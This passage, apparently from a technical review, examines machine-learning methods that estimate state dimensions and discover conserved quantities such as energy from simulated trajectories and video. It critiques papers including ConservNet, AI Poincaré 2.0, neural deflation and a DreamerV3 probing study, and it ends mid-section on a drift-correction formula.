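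Those four linear quantities are the two components of the total momentum and the two coordinates of the centre of mass. Energy and angular momentum bring the total to six. But the centre of mass stays still only if the total momentum is zero; otherwise it drifts in a straight line. The count from a single trajectory therefore includes anything that happens to be constant on that trajectory. Liu and Tegmark accept this, and note that in a video, a pixel that stays black would count as a conserved quantity.

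The method can also detect quantities that are conserved only for a while. Liu and Tegmark changed the force of gravity from 1/r² to 1/r^(2+ε), which makes the ellipse turn by an angle of roughly ε per orbit. The count stayed at three for about 1/ε orbits and then fell as the turning ellipse filled a surface. For the double pendulum, the count was two for small swings but rose to three when both arms started at about 65°, where the motion repeats exactly. The third quantity is specific to that orbit and is not a law that holds for neighbouring ones.

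### Measuring the dimension of a latent space

With video, the researcher doesn't know the state dimension d in advance. *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimates it from a trained network. An autoencoder compresses two consecutive frames into a latent vector of 64 or 8,192 numbers and predicts the next two frames from it. These vectors have far more coordinates than the system has state variables, but they should lie on a surface whose dimension is d. Shrinking the vector until the predictions failed did not give d, because the predictions deteriorated while the vector still had more than d coordinates.

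Chen and colleagues instead use an estimator that Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, derived from the distances between neighbouring points. On a curve, doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours within it. On a surface, it quadruples the number, and in m dimensions it multiplies it by 2ᵐ. If T_j is the distance from a latent vector to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at that vector is

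m = (k − 2) / [log(T_k/T₁) + log(T_k/T₂) + … + log(T_k/T_{k−1})],

where k is the number of neighbours used. The researcher averages the estimate over all the vectors. Chen and colleagues print the formula upside down, which would give about 1/4 for a four-dimensional system, so their results presumably come from the correct version.

They round each estimate to the nearest even number, reasoning that positions and velocities come in pairs. This gave the correct dimension for every system whose dimension they knew, including 4 for a double pendulum and 6 for one with an elastic arm. But the rounding can hide an error of almost 1, and it assumes that the system is mechanical.

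Later studies give the unrounded values. In *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*, Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) re-ran the original method and compared it with their own network, TIDE, which they trained to produce latent vectors that change smoothly over time. In *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, Huang, Cho and Chen (2024) also used smooth variables, but introduced them in a second network, after measuring the dimension with the original method.

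| System | True dimension | Original method, 2026 re-run | TIDE | Original method, 2024 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 2 | – | – | 1.96 |
| Circular motion | 2 | 2.10 | 2.13 | – |
| Pendulum | 2 | 2.15 | 2.17 | 2.10 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 3.52 | 4.02 | 4.39 |
| Elastic double pendulum | 6 | 4.46 | 6.00 | – |

All the estimates are accurate for two-dimensional systems. For the double pendulum, the two studies that used the original method differ by 0.87, although each reports an uncertainty of less than 0.1. These uncertainties cover repeated training and different data splits, but evidently do not include some larger source of error. The re-run also gives 4.46 for the elastic double pendulum, which would round to 4, whereas Chen and colleagues reported 6.

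Higher dimensions are harder to estimate because they require far more data. Halving the typical distance between neighbours takes 4 times as many points in two dimensions and 64 times as many in six. TIDE does much better on the elastic double pendulum, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its smooth latent vectors. But they also switched to an estimator that uses the angles between neighbours as well as the distances. Applying both estimators to both networks would show which change helped.

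Estimates are hard to judge for systems with no known answer. For video of a flame, the original method gives 10.4 and TIDE gives 8.0. For fluid flowing past a cylinder, Huang and colleagues obtained 2.52. They rounded this to 3, which agrees with earlier mathematical analyses, but the even-number rule would have given 2.

Methods based on variance alone can overestimate the dimension of a curved latent space. The participation ratio, for example, measures how evenly the variance is spread over different directions. It is 2 for a circle, which has only one dimension. For the eight-number version of their pendulum encoder, Martini and colleagues obtained a participation ratio slightly above the true dimension of 2.

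*Discovering Phase Space Structure in Learned Hamiltonian Systems* (2025) reports correct counts of position-like coordinates in all 11 of its tests, using PCA and a network trained to keep its latent space compact. This count can differ from the number of conserved quantities. A pendulum has one of each, but a double pendulum has two position-like coordinates and, at high energy, only one conserved quantity.

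### Comparing one trajectory with many

The same latent space could supply both numbers needed to calculate the number of conserved quantities, n = d − s. Latent vectors pooled from many trajectories with different energies should fill all d dimensions of the state space, while vectors from a single trajectory should fill only s. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates doesn't alter either dimension, so the network could encode the state in any such form. Pixels that are black in every video wouldn't be counted as conserved quantities, because they don't add to d.

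Chen, Zhang, Huang and their colleagues report only the pooled dimension. The circular-motion videos would make a good first test. Angular velocity is constant within each video but differs between videos, so the pooled dimension should be 2 and the dimension of a single video should be 1. The difference of 1 corresponds to the one conserved quantity, angular velocity. The pooled estimates, 2.10 and 2.13, are consistent with the expected value of 2.

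The pendulums in the videos would need to differ in energy but not in the length or mass of their rods. If they all had the same energy, the pooled vectors would lie on one closed curve and the count would be 0. If energy varied but the rods also differed in length and mass, as in the driven pendulum videos discussed earlier, the pooled dimension would rise by two. Length and mass would then be counted as conserved quantities, although they are fixed properties of the pendulum and not functions of its angle and angular velocity.

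Estimating the dimension of a single trajectory is probably the hardest part. In a video at 60 frames per second, the nearest neighbours of a latent vector usually come from the frames just before and after it. These lie along a curve, so an estimator that relies on them gives s = 1 even for a chaotic double pendulum, and the subtraction gives three conserved quantities instead of one. Excluding neighbours that are close in time solves this problem but requires a long recording. Huang and colleagues' double-pendulum videos each have 660 frames (11 seconds), compared with a million time steps in Liu and Tegmark's simulation. The real pendulum also loses energy to friction, so a longer recording would be less useful for detecting energy conservation.

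Another problem is that very regular motion can violate the Levina–Bickel formula's assumption that points are scattered randomly over the region. For example, the frames of steady circular motion may be evenly spaced around a circle, so each point has two nearest neighbours at the same distance and two more at twice that distance. The formula then gives 0.72 with k = 3 and 1.44 with k = 4, although the true dimension is 1. *Complexity of Quantum Trajectories* (2026) describes a similar failure in simulations of a quantum system. With the most regular motion, the distances to the two nearest neighbours did not follow the distribution that the estimator assumes, so the study could not estimate the dimension of single trajectories. A tiny amount of chaos made the estimate possible.

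The latent space may also break a continuous motion into pieces. Zhang and colleagues found that the state variables from the original method jump between distant parts of the space from one frame to the next, and Huang and colleagues found the same. For the pendulum, smoothing reduced the variables' largest rate of change, relative to their range, from 42.8 to 7.4. These measurements are for the final, compressed variables. If the larger latent vectors are fragmented too, the breaks would distort the neighbour distances in a single trajectory.

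Lu and colleagues treat each trajectory's whole level set as one point and measure the dimension of the collection of these points, which avoids subtracting two uncertain estimates. For example, a pendulum's closed curves form a one-dimensional family because energy alone determines which curve the pendulum follows. The method still requires each trajectory to cover its level set well enough to reveal the set's shape.

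### Conservation laws that exist only locally

A short recording can greatly exaggerate the number of conserved quantities. Until a trajectory returns close to its earlier path, it is a one-dimensional curve, so the formula gives d − 1 for any system. Even a long recording may be too short. *Learning the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Fermi-Pasta-Ulam-Tsingou Trajectories* (2026) studies a chain of 32 oscillators joined by slightly nonlinear springs. Using an autoencoder, it finds that the chain's trajectory is two-dimensional when the nonlinearity is weak and three-dimensional when it is stronger. The state has 64 numbers, so the formula would give 62 and 61 conserved quantities. Physicists generally expect such a chain to conserve only its energy exactly, so these counts reflect how little of the state space the chain explored during the simulation.

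The flow-box theorem implies that every smooth system has d − 1 conserved quantities near any state that is not at rest. A smooth change of coordinates turns the nearby trajectories into parallel straight lines. One coordinate runs along the lines, and the other d − 1 stay constant on each line.

In October 2026, Adriazola and colleagues studied which of these local quantities persist as the region grows. For each region, they used a technique called neural deflation to train up to d − 1 networks one after another, each to output a conserved quantity independent of the earlier ones. The count is the number of networks that succeed before the error rises sharply. The method requires the direction of the flow at every sampled state, but not trajectories or labels.

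They first tested the outward flow described earlier, which conserves y/x along each ray. In a square centred on (2, 0), a network learned a conserved quantity as long as the square did not reach the origin. When the square did reach it, the error rose sharply at the origin, where rays with different values of y/x meet. For motion in circles around the origin, the conserved quantity x² + y² remained, even though the origin is a rest point there too.

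A harder test was the Hénon–Heiles system, a standard model of chaos in which a particle moves in a two-dimensional energy well whose shape depends on a parameter ε. The system has two global conserved quantities when ε = −1/3 and only its energy when ε is larger. In a small box around a moving state, the method found three conserved quantities for all six values of ε, as the theorem predicts. The third disappeared when the box reached the rest point at the origin. The table shows what happened to the second as the researchers enlarged this box and, separately, a region containing all states up to a given energy.

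| ε | True number | Second quantity, growing box | Second quantity, growing energy range |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/3 | 2 | Survives | Survives |
| −0.3 | 1 | Survives | Survives |
| −0.2 | 1 | No clear loss | Lost as the range grows |
| −0.1 | 1 | Lost as the box grows | Missing from the start |

At ε = −0.3 the method gives the wrong number in both tests. The second conserved quantity of the ε = −1/3 system is still almost constant there, and the violation is too small to distinguish from the networks' ordinary training error. Adriazola and colleagues calculated that the average squared violation is roughly proportional to (ε + 1/3)², so it is about 100 times larger at ε = 0 than at ε = −0.3. They conclude that the method can show how close a system is to having a second conserved quantity, but can't determine exactly when that quantity ceases to exist.

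For the double pendulum, the count fell from three to two and then to one as the box grew. The third quantity disappeared even before the box reached a rest point. Adriazola and colleagues suggest that a trajectory may have left the box and come back. A conserved quantity must have the same value on both passes, but a quantity defined only locally may not. The second quantity disappeared gradually at higher energies. The researchers expected it to fail where the motion was chaotic, but the errors did not match a map of the chaotic regions, and their pattern changed between training runs.

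This method could also be applied to a latent space like that of Huang and colleagues, who train a network that gives the direction of motion at every point in it. The count would then describe the learned dynamics, which may differ from the real ones. For the mass on a spring, the learned dynamics had an average frequency of 10.6 radians per second, compared with a true value of 8.9, and small errors sometimes kept the loops from closing exactly. A small gap in a loop could mean that the model gains or loses energy. But the Hénon–Heiles results show that the method may still count a quantity as conserved when it drifts only slightly.

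## Can a conserved quantity be learned from trajectories without labels?

Several methods have recovered energy or angular momentum from simulated motion without using the true values. They all look for a function of the state that barely changes along a trajectory but differs between trajectories, whereas counting by dimension gives only the number of conserved quantities. This criterion can't distinguish the energy from its square or some other function of it, and a poorly chosen loss can keep a network from finding any of these.

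### Why constancy alone is not enough

A network trained only to keep its output constant along each trajectory can succeed by outputting the same number for every state. Ha and Jeong (2021), in *Discovering conservation laws from trajectories via machine learning*, proved that a constant function minimizes such a loss. When they trained a network this way, the loss quickly fell to almost zero and the output was nearly constant everywhere.

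Ray (2026), in *From Data to Laws*, met the same problem when searching for formulas on the Lorenz system, a chaotic convection model used as a test case with no conservation law. One formula varied along a trajectory by only 0.05% of its mean, well within the 1% limit for accepting a law. But its average differed between trajectories by only about a sixth as much as it fluctuated within them. Ray requires this ratio to be at least 10, so the formula failed.

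Dividing by the mean makes the 1% limit easy to meet. For a mass on a spring that oscillates with amplitude 1, x² + 1,000 varies by only 0.035% of its mean, although x² is not conserved.

This may explain one of Ray's reported successes. The springs in that test differ in stiffness and mass, but the network receives only position and momentum. The trajectories are ellipses of different shapes that cross one another, so only a constant function can keep its value along all of them. Ray nevertheless reports a trigonometric formula that varies by 0.01% of its mean. The formula is probably nearly constant, but then it should have failed the comparison between trajectories. Ray also counts "no law" as the right answer for a frictionless double pendulum, even though it conserves energy.

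### The invariance ratio

The invariance ratio puts both conditions into one number. For a function f, let W be its variance within a trajectory, averaged over trajectories, and let B be the variance of its trajectory averages. If all trajectories have the same length, the total variance is W + B, and

invariance ratio = W / (W + B).

The invariance ratio is 0 for a conserved quantity and 1 for a function whose average is the same on every trajectory. Adding a constant to f or rescaling it doesn't change the ratio. A constant function gives 0/0, so it can't be selected. Ray's loss uses W/B, which ranks functions in the same order. The Lorenz formula has a ratio of about 0.98.

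If f is a weighted sum of chosen features, f = w·φ(z), no network is needed. Both variances are then quadratic in the weights:

W = wᵀC_within w,  W + B = wᵀC_total w,

where C_within is the average covariance matrix of the features within a trajectory and C_total is their covariance matrix over all the data. Setting the gradient of the ratio to zero gives

C_within w = ρ C_total w,

which is a generalised eigenvalue problem. Each eigenvalue ρ is the invariance ratio of the function that its eigenvector defines, and the smallest is the lowest ratio that any weighted sum of the features can reach.

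A mass on a spring gives a simple example. In units where mass and stiffness equal 1, x = A cos t and v = −A sin t. Let the features be x² and v², and let half the trajectories have A² = 1 and half A² = 3, each covering whole cycles. Within a trajectory, x² and v² each have variance A⁴/8 and their covariance is −A⁴/8. The mean of A⁴ is 5, so these average 5/8 and −5/8. The trajectory averages of x² and v² both equal A²/2, which adds 1/4 to every entry of the total covariance matrix:

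C_within = [5/8, −5/8; −5/8, 5/8],  C_total = [7/8, −3/8; −3/8, 7/8].

| Function | Variance within trajectories | Total variance | Invariance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + v² | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x² | 5/8 | 7/8 | 0.71 |
| x² − v² | 5/2 | 5/2 | 1 |

The eigenvectors are x² + v², which is twice the energy, and x² − v², which swings evenly around zero on every trajectory.

Jakovác, Kurbucz and Pósfay (2022), in *Reconstruction of observed mechanical motions with Artificial Intelligence tools*, solve a simpler problem. They minimise the change in f along a trajectory while fixing the length of w, which gives an ordinary eigenvalue problem. They note that a useful quantity must also distinguish between motions, but their equation doesn't enforce this.

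Fixing the length of w favours small features. Suppose the spring's amplitude is 0.1 and the measurements of x and v have noise of 0.001. The noise gives (x² + v²)/√2 a variance of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ within a trajectory. The variance of x⁴ is only about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹, so the method would select x⁴ instead of the energy. Dividing by the total variance removes this advantage. Ray uses the simpler version for polynomials, with a feature list that includes the constant 1, which has no variance and has to be removed before the method can find anything else.

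*Machine Learning Conservation Laws of Dynamical systems* also avoids training a network. It gives each trajectory an unknown label, uses kernel regression to express the best-fitting function in terms of the labels, and then solves for the labels.

### Four methods and what they need

Building a conserved quantity from a list of features works only if the list contains the right ones, such as cos θ for a pendulum. Neural networks don't need such a list, and a method based on the shapes of trajectories needs neither a list nor a network.

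| Method | What it needs | What it minimises or compares | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConservNet | States grouped by trajectory | Variance within a group, with a required variance after adding noise | One conserved quantity |
| AI Poincaré 2.0 | The equations of motion | Alignment between the flow and each network's gradient, plus an independence penalty | Several quantities and their number |
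| Neural deflation | The equations, or a model learned from trajectories | The same alignment, divided by a measure of how new the quantity is | Quantities one at a time, and their number |
| Optimal transport | Trajectories that cover their level sets | Distances between whole trajectories | The number of quantities and their values |

Ha and Jeong's ConservNet prevents a constant output by adding random noise to the states. For each trajectory, the loss is

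Var[F(z)] + |Q − Var[F(z + noise)]|,

with Q = 1. The output F must stay constant on the trajectory but vary by a set amount on states moved slightly off it. In practice, they use standard deviations in place of variances. The network needs to know which states belong together, but not their order in time.

With 20 groups of 100 states, the output closely followed the true conserved quantity for three invented formulas, a predator–prey model and a planet's orbit. An alternative network, trained to classify whether two states came from the same trajectory, was much less reliable. Its correlation with the true value was 0.998 on one run and 0.154 on another with the same settings.

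Ha and Jeong also tested ConservNet on a single recording of a real double pendulum. They trained it on the first 6.5 seconds, and its output stayed steady for the remaining 1.6 seconds. Plots of the output looked similar to plots of the ideal energy. But with only one trajectory, training can't test whether the learned function differs between trajectories. A function that measured distance from the recorded curve would satisfy the training loss just as well. The main evidence that the network found the energy is therefore that the plots look similar.

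AI Poincaré 2.0, by Liu and colleagues, turns the condition ∇H · f = 0 into a loss, the average squared cosine of the angle between ∇H and f. Using the angle prevents a network from lowering the loss by making H very small. The method trains one network per state variable and penalises networks whose gradients point in similar directions. It then counts the linearly independent gradients.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a planet's orbit, a damped oscillator, two-dimensional oscillators, a three-body system, a shallow-water wave equation and a nonlinear Schrödinger equation. The counts of conserved quantities largely agreed with theory, and a separate search found formulas for 16 of the 21 quantities in their results table (they give the total as 20). The method also found a conserved quantity they had not expected, for an oscillator with frequencies in the ratio 1:2.

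The number of conserved quantities found depends on which functions the networks can represent. For three equal masses, unrestricted networks found 11, the maximum for a state of 12 numbers. When Liu and colleagues required each quantity to be a sum of terms for single bodies and terms for the distances between pairs, the networks found only the four familiar ones. With masses in the ratio 400:20:1, they found five, probably because some quantities are nearly conserved when one body is much heavier than the others.

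### Learning one quantity at a time

Zhu, Zhang and Kevrekidis (2023), in *Machine learning independent conservation laws through neural deflation*, object that AI Poincaré 2.0 pushes gradients to be perpendicular, whereas independence requires only that they be linearly independent. A correct set of conserved quantities can therefore have a loss above zero, which makes the loss hard to interpret. Their method, neural deflation, gives the K-th quantity a loss of

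(C + I) / (K · Sᵅ).

C is the squared-cosine error, and S is the share of the new gradient that lies outside the directions of the earlier gradients. The exponent α is usually 1. If the new quantity nearly duplicates an earlier one, S is close to 0 and the loss is large.

The term I also requires the quantities to be in involution, meaning that each stays constant when any of the others replaces the energy in Hamilton's equations. At most d/2 independent quantities can satisfy this condition. A planet's energy and angular momentum do, but the direction of its ellipse does not, because motion generated by the angular momentum rotates the orbit. A full set for the planet therefore has two quantities instead of the three it would have without the condition. Adriazola and colleagues omitted this term from the version they used on growing regions.

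Zhu and colleagues found the expected d/2 conserved quantities for two-dimensional oscillators and two chains of interacting particles, the Toda and Calogero systems. For Fermi–Pasta–Ulam–Tsingou chains of 5 to 10 particles, the method found one quantity instead of two. The missing quantity may have been the total momentum, which is only a sum of the particles' momenta.

They also report six quantities in involution for three gravitating bodies and conclude that the method correctly identified the problem as integrable, meaning that it has the full d/2 such quantities. But the three-body problem is not integrable. The sampling range could explain the result, because they drew positions and velocities from −1,000 to 1,000. If the masses and the gravitational constant equal 1, as in AI Poincaré 2.0, bodies 1,000 units apart accelerate at about 10⁻⁶ while moving at speeds of several hundred.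 The bodies would then travel in almost straight lines, and the two momentum components of each body would be six nearly conserved quantities.

In *Data-Driven Discovery of Conservation Laws from Trajectories via Neural Deflation*, Chen, Kevrekidis and colleagues (2024) train a Hamiltonian network on trajectories and then apply deflation to its learned equations. For six Calogero–Moser particles, the method found the correct number of conserved quantities, six, and the loss jumped even more clearly after the sixth than it did with the true equations. But the particles interact only in brief collisions, which the estimates of acceleration mostly missed. The network therefore learned the wrong dynamics, with almost no forces, and the method counted six quantities because each particle's momentum is conserved in such a system.

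Chen and colleagues also found the correct number of conserved quantities for a six-particle Toda chain (six) and a discrete sine-Gordon chain (one). For the Fermi–Pasta–Ulam–Tsingou chain, they again found one instead of two.

### Comparing the shapes of trajectories

Lu and colleagues treat each trajectory as a cloud of points. For every pair of trajectories, they find the way to move one cloud onto the other that minimizes the mean squared distance the points move. The square root of that minimum is the Wasserstein distance between the trajectories. They then use diffusion maps to arrange the trajectories so that those separated by a small Wasserstein distance are close together. The number of dimensions this arrangement needs is the number of conserved quantities that vary in the data, and a trajectory's position in the arrangement encodes the values of those quantities.

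For a mass on a spring, the result can be worked out exactly. The trajectories are circles of radius r = √(2E), and the cheapest plan moves every point straight outwards or inwards, so the distance between two trajectories is |r₁ − r₂|. If the radii are evenly spread up to a maximum energy E₀, the first coordinate of the diffusion map is

cos(π√(E/E₀)),

which falls steadily as the energy rises. In a simulation, the computed coordinate matched this formula with R² = 0.9995, and with 0.9961 when the method received only positions.

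The other tests were single and double pendulums, a planet's orbit, shallow-water waves and an oscillating chemical pattern. Lu and colleagues report that the method found the number of conserved quantities and their values. The method doesn't use the equations or the order of the states in time, but each trajectory has to cover its level set.

### E, E² and mixtures score alike

E, E² and √E are all conserved, so they all have an invariance ratio of 0. When a system conserves both energy and angular momentum, any non-constant function of the two also has a ratio of 0. Adriazola and colleagues point out that a smooth, invertible transformation of a set of conserved quantities gives another, equally valid set. The data can determine how many conserved quantities there are, but not which ones a method should return.

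Which conserved quantity a method finds depends on details of the method. For a two-dimensional oscillator with equal frequencies, the formula search in AI Poincaré 2.0 returned xy + p_x p_y instead of the angular momentum because it tries plus signs before minus signs. On planetary orbits, ConservNet found the angular momentum first, and found the energy only when Ha and Jeong gave it orbits that all had the same angular momentum. They suggest this happened because angular momentum varied about ten times as much as energy in their data, and their loss may favour functions with steep gradients.

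The selection problem also affects how researchers score these methods. Suppose the energy E is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A linear function of E explains 94% of the variance in E² and 90% in cos(π√E), but none in (E − ½)². All three are conserved because they depend only on E. A low correlation with the energy therefore doesn't prove a network failed to find a conserved quantity. Averaging the network's output within narrow energy bins would be a fairer test, because those averages would explain nearly all the variance in each of the three functions.

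### A benchmark in which conservation alone failed

Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Is Not Physics*, a course project at Yale, trained networks on up to 500,000 simulated pendulum and spring trajectories and up to a million of a projectile. Each trajectory had 200 steps of 0.005 seconds. The loss was

mean of [f(next state) − f(state)]² + λ · max(0, ε − variance of f over starting states).

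The second term penalises the network only if its output varies too little between trajectories. Another version of the network also had to match the true energy at the start of each trajectory, up to scale and offset. The table gives the squared correlation between each network's output and the true energy.

| System | Conservation alone | With energy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.0006 | 0.997 |
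| Spring | 0.0002 | 0.996 |
| Projectile | 0.711 | 0.997 |

Bukowski and colleagues attribute the low scores to the selection problem, which is that many functions are conserved and labels are needed to pick out the energy. The results don't fit this explanation. A pendulum or a spring has only one independent conserved quantity, so everything it conserves is a function of the energy. A conserved output could still have a correlation near zero if it fell and then rose with energy, like (E − ½)², but it would be a strange coincidence for this to happen so exactly in both systems. The projectile has three independent conserved quantities, including its energy and horizontal velocity, so selection should be hardest there, but its score was by far the highest.

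The energy labels also provide more supervision than the term "weak supervision" suggests, because the network receives a label for every trajectory and the starting states cover a wide range of motions. Fitting those labels might be enough to reach 0.99 without any conservation term. Training a network on the labels alone would test this.

### A penalty of one part in a thousand

The size of the one-step penalty is a better explanation. The spring in this benchmark has stiffness 10 and mass 1, so it oscillates at ω = √10, about 3.16 radians per second. Its potential energy minus its kinetic energy, 5x² − ½v², is the counterpart of x² − v² in the earlier example. This difference oscillates at 2ω and averages almost exactly zero over one second, so its invariance ratio is close to 1, the worst possible value.

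For an oscillation at frequency 2ω, the mean squared change over a short step Δt is about (2ω)²Δt² times the variance:

4 × 10 × 0.005² = 0.001.

The loss therefore penalises one of the least conserved functions available by only 0.001 times its variance, and the position x, which oscillates at half the frequency, by only 0.00025 times its variance. The figures are nearly the same for small swings of the pendulum, whose frequency is √9.81.

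The second term helps little. If the network outputs 5x² − ½v², scaled so that its variance is ε, the second term is zero and the total loss is about 0.001ε, compared with λε for a constant output. With λ = 1, the value that Bukowski and colleagues used for a related model, the network can get a loss 99.9% lower than that of a constant output without learning anything conserved, and it could easily stop improving there.

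The principle still holds for this loss, because only a conserved function can reduce it to exactly zero. The likely problem is that functions far from conserved can bring the loss so close to zero that training has little left to reduce. Comparing two randomly chosen times from the same trajectory, instead of consecutive ones, would raise the penalty on 5x² − ½v² from 0.001 to about twice the function's variance. ConservNet and Ray's loss compare states across a whole trajectory, as does the invariance ratio, which Bao applied to the hidden states of DreamerV3.

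Bukowski and colleagues trained only one network per condition, so an unlucky run could also have contributed to their result. Retraining the same networks several times on the same trajectories, with the invariance ratio as the loss, would test this explanation. If the outputs still showed no relation to energy, even within narrow energy bins, the step size would not be the main problem.

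## Can a conservation law be recovered from a trained network?

Researchers can look for a conservation law inside a trained network instead of in the raw data. In small simulated systems, such searches have recovered momentum, angular momentum and a quantity close to energy. Showing that the network's predictions obey the law is harder, because a search can also pick up regularities that come from the data passing through the network.

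### From a network's symmetries to a conserved quantity

Mototake (2020), in *Interpretable Conservation Law Estimation by Deriving the Symmetries of Dynamics*, used a trained network to find a symmetry of the motion and then applied Noether's theorem to calculate the conserved quantity that goes with it. The method has five steps:

1. Train an autoencoder on vectors that contain a state and the state a moment later, all from motion at one energy. Because the autoencoder has to compress each vector, it learns to reproduce only vectors that resemble real motion.
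2. Apply a candidate transformation, written as a matrix, to all the data and measure how badly the autoencoder reproduces the result. A small error means that the transformed data still look like real motion.
3. Sample thousands of matrices, favouring those with small errors. Several samplers run at different noise levels and exchange results, which stops them from getting stuck.
4. Fit polynomial relations between the entries of the sampled matrices. For rotations, one of these is a₁₁² + a₂₁² = 1.
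5. Differentiate the relations at the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged. This gives a tiny transformation (δq, δp) of position and momentum, and Noether's theorem gives the conserved quantity G through δq = ∂G/∂p and δp = −∂G/∂q.

For example, if the symmetry is a shift in position, then δq is a constant ε and δp is zero, so G = εp and momentum is conserved.

Mototake used an autoencoder to recover momentum for a body moving at constant speed and angular momentum for a body orbiting a fixed centre. In a purely geometrical test on a half sphere, the method found both rotations and mirror reflections. For the orbit, it found only rotations, which is correct because a reflection would reverse the direction of travel. The autoencoder had therefore captured the motion as well as the shape of the orbit.

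The orbit test is weaker than it looks, because all the data came from one circular orbit of radius 1. Rotating a circular orbit has the same effect as waiting for the body to move along it, so the data can't show whether the force is the same in all directions. Suppose we add (r − 1)² cos θ to the potential energy, where r is the distance from the centre and θ is the direction. This term and its slope are zero at r = 1, so the circular orbit doesn't change. Mototake's method would still report that angular momentum is conserved, even though it would not be conserved on any other orbit.

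The most ambitious test was a simulated swarm of 200 individuals circling in a ring, like a school of fish. The fitted transformation was

[0.019, 1; −0.928, 0.026],

which is close to a rotation, [0, 1; −1, 0]. Taken literally, it has no conserved quantity, because the equations for G have a solution only if the diagonal entries are zero and the other two are exactly opposite. Mototake rounded the entries to one decimal place and obtained angular momentum, in agreement with an earlier study of such swarms. But the rules that steer the individuals are not Hamilton's equations, so Noether's theorem doesn't guarantee the result. Drag that acts equally in all directions, for example, preserves rotational symmetry while angular momentum decays. Computing the angular momentum along the recorded paths would be a simple check.

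The 2020 tests covered one conservation law at a time and only transformations that a matrix and a shift can describe. *Extracting Nonlinear Symmetries from Trained Neural Networks on Dynamics Data* (Mototake, 2023) extended the method to the symmetry behind the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector of a planet's orbit. According to Mototake's 2026 talk, *Toward scientific discovery with AI Part II*, this involves rewriting the orbit in a larger set of coordinates. Choosing these coordinates takes prior knowledge of the problem. Estimates also become harder as the number of conservation laws or state variables grows, according to the same talk.

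*Explicit Discovery of Nonlinear Symmetries from Dynamic Data* (2025) finds symmetries without sampling. It uses a trained network's Jacobian, which gives the response of each output to a small change in each input, to set up linear equations for the unknown symmetries. Solving them gives the number of symmetries and their formulas. Using these symmetries to generate extra training data made long rollouts over 20% more accurate for networks that simulate fields such as fluids.

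### An energy-like function inside DreamerV3

Bao searched DreamerV3, a network that normally learns to control an agent and was not designed to find physical laws. Bao trained only the part that predicts what happens next, which has 13.5 million parameters, on 204 short videos of a frictionless pendulum and set aside another 52 videos for the search. The network never received the pendulum's angle, velocity or energy.

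Bao recorded the network's recurrent state, the vector that carries information from frame to frame, and kept the 12 directions in which it varied most. Each candidate was a weighted sum of the 1,819 possible products of up to four of the state's coordinates along these directions, with repeats allowed. The products are needed because energy contains the square of the velocity, and because the network may encode the angle and velocity in a distorted form. The recovered function had a correlation of 0.97 with the energy when eight or more directions were kept, but only 0.72 with six.

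The search first solves the eigenvalue problem for the invariance ratio, described in the previous section, and keeps the eight most conserved combinations. It then chooses a function C from these eight by how well it fits

F ≈ B∇C,

where F is the change that the network itself predicts over one step and B is a matrix that satisfies Bᵀ = −B. Hamilton's equations have this form. For a mass on a spring with position q and momentum p, the gradient of the energy is (q, p), the flow is (p, −q) and B is [0, 1; −1, 0]. The fit helps to separate E from E², which are equally well conserved. The gradient of E² is 2E times the gradient of E, so it would need a different B at each energy.

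This second criterion did little. The fit left a residual of 0.83–0.87, which suggests that it explained only a small part of the predicted change. This is expected, because B generally stops being constant when a network encodes the state in curved coordinates. Choosing C by conservation alone gave a correlation with energy of 0.950, compared with 0.973 for the full rule. The fit mainly improved consistency, reducing the spread between the three trained networks from 0.035 to 0.008.

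The table compares these networks with untrained copies and with networks trained on a damped pendulum. The last column gives results on held-out data for the function selected using conservation as the only criterion.

| Networks | Correlation of C with energy | Invariance ratio of C | Held-out ratio, conservation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 trained, no friction | 0.967–0.975 | 0.00007–0.00013 | 0.003–0.012 |
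| 6 untrained | 0.170–0.908 | – | – |
| 3 trained, damped | 0.018–0.090 | 0.20–0.27 | 0.983–0.994 |

Bao puts more weight on the consistency of the trained networks than on the correlation alone, because one untrained network reached 0.908. All three trained networks also scored above all six untrained ones, which would have a 1 in 84 chance of happening if training made no difference.

### A control with nothing to find

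A damped pendulum has no continuous conserved quantity apart from constants, so the search should find nothing. But Bao had to choose the friction carefully. With too much, the pendulums all stop almost at once, and many functions look constant because nothing is moving. Bao chose a level that removed 17% of the energy per swing, and about a third of the original spread between trajectories remained late in the videos.

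As expected, the search failed on the damped networks, with correlations of at most 0.09. It returned something other than energy because energy was no longer conserved. These networks may still contain information about energy, and a probe for it might well succeed, because predicting the video requires the angle and velocity.

The null result also depends on the candidate functions being fairly simple. A more flexible search over short videos might have found the discontinuous quantity that a damped oscillator conserves. Bao therefore claims only that the damped networks contain no conserved function of the kind tested.

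### Real frames can do the conserving

The invariance ratios in the table come from networks that received a new real frame at every step. The frames show a pendulum whose energy is constant, apart from small oscillations caused by the simulator. Any network that encodes the angle and velocity will therefore contain a function that stays constant, even if its own predictions would gain or lose energy. The damped comparison shows that the search doesn't find a conservation law when there is none. It doesn't show that a network's predictions obey the law found by the search, because the damped networks also received damped video.

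A world model's hidden state can be accurate while the model receives real frames but become inaccurate soon after they stop. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider ran three kinds of world model forward without new observations and compared the predicted hidden states with those encoded from the real future observations. On video of a pole balanced on a cart, DreamerV3's predictions explained 64% of the variance after ten steps, compared with 95% when the model received the true state instead of images. For TD-MPC2, another model built for control, the figures were 30% and 97%. LeWorldModel's predictions still explained 97% from video, so such rapid drift is not inevitable.

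Probe errors did little to predict these failures. Across the three test environments, they were mostly 0–7% for positions and 3–22% for velocities, as a share of the error of a probe trained on shuffled labels. In models trained on video, probes recovered velocity less accurately than position. A 10% error in velocity produces an error of about 20% in kinetic energy.

### Correcting the drift

Bao's function C did drift when DreamerV3 ran on its own predictions. To test whether this drift contributed to the prediction error, Bao pushed the hidden state back towards its starting level set after every step:

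z ← z − α(C(z) − C₀) ∇C(z)/‖∇C(z)‖².

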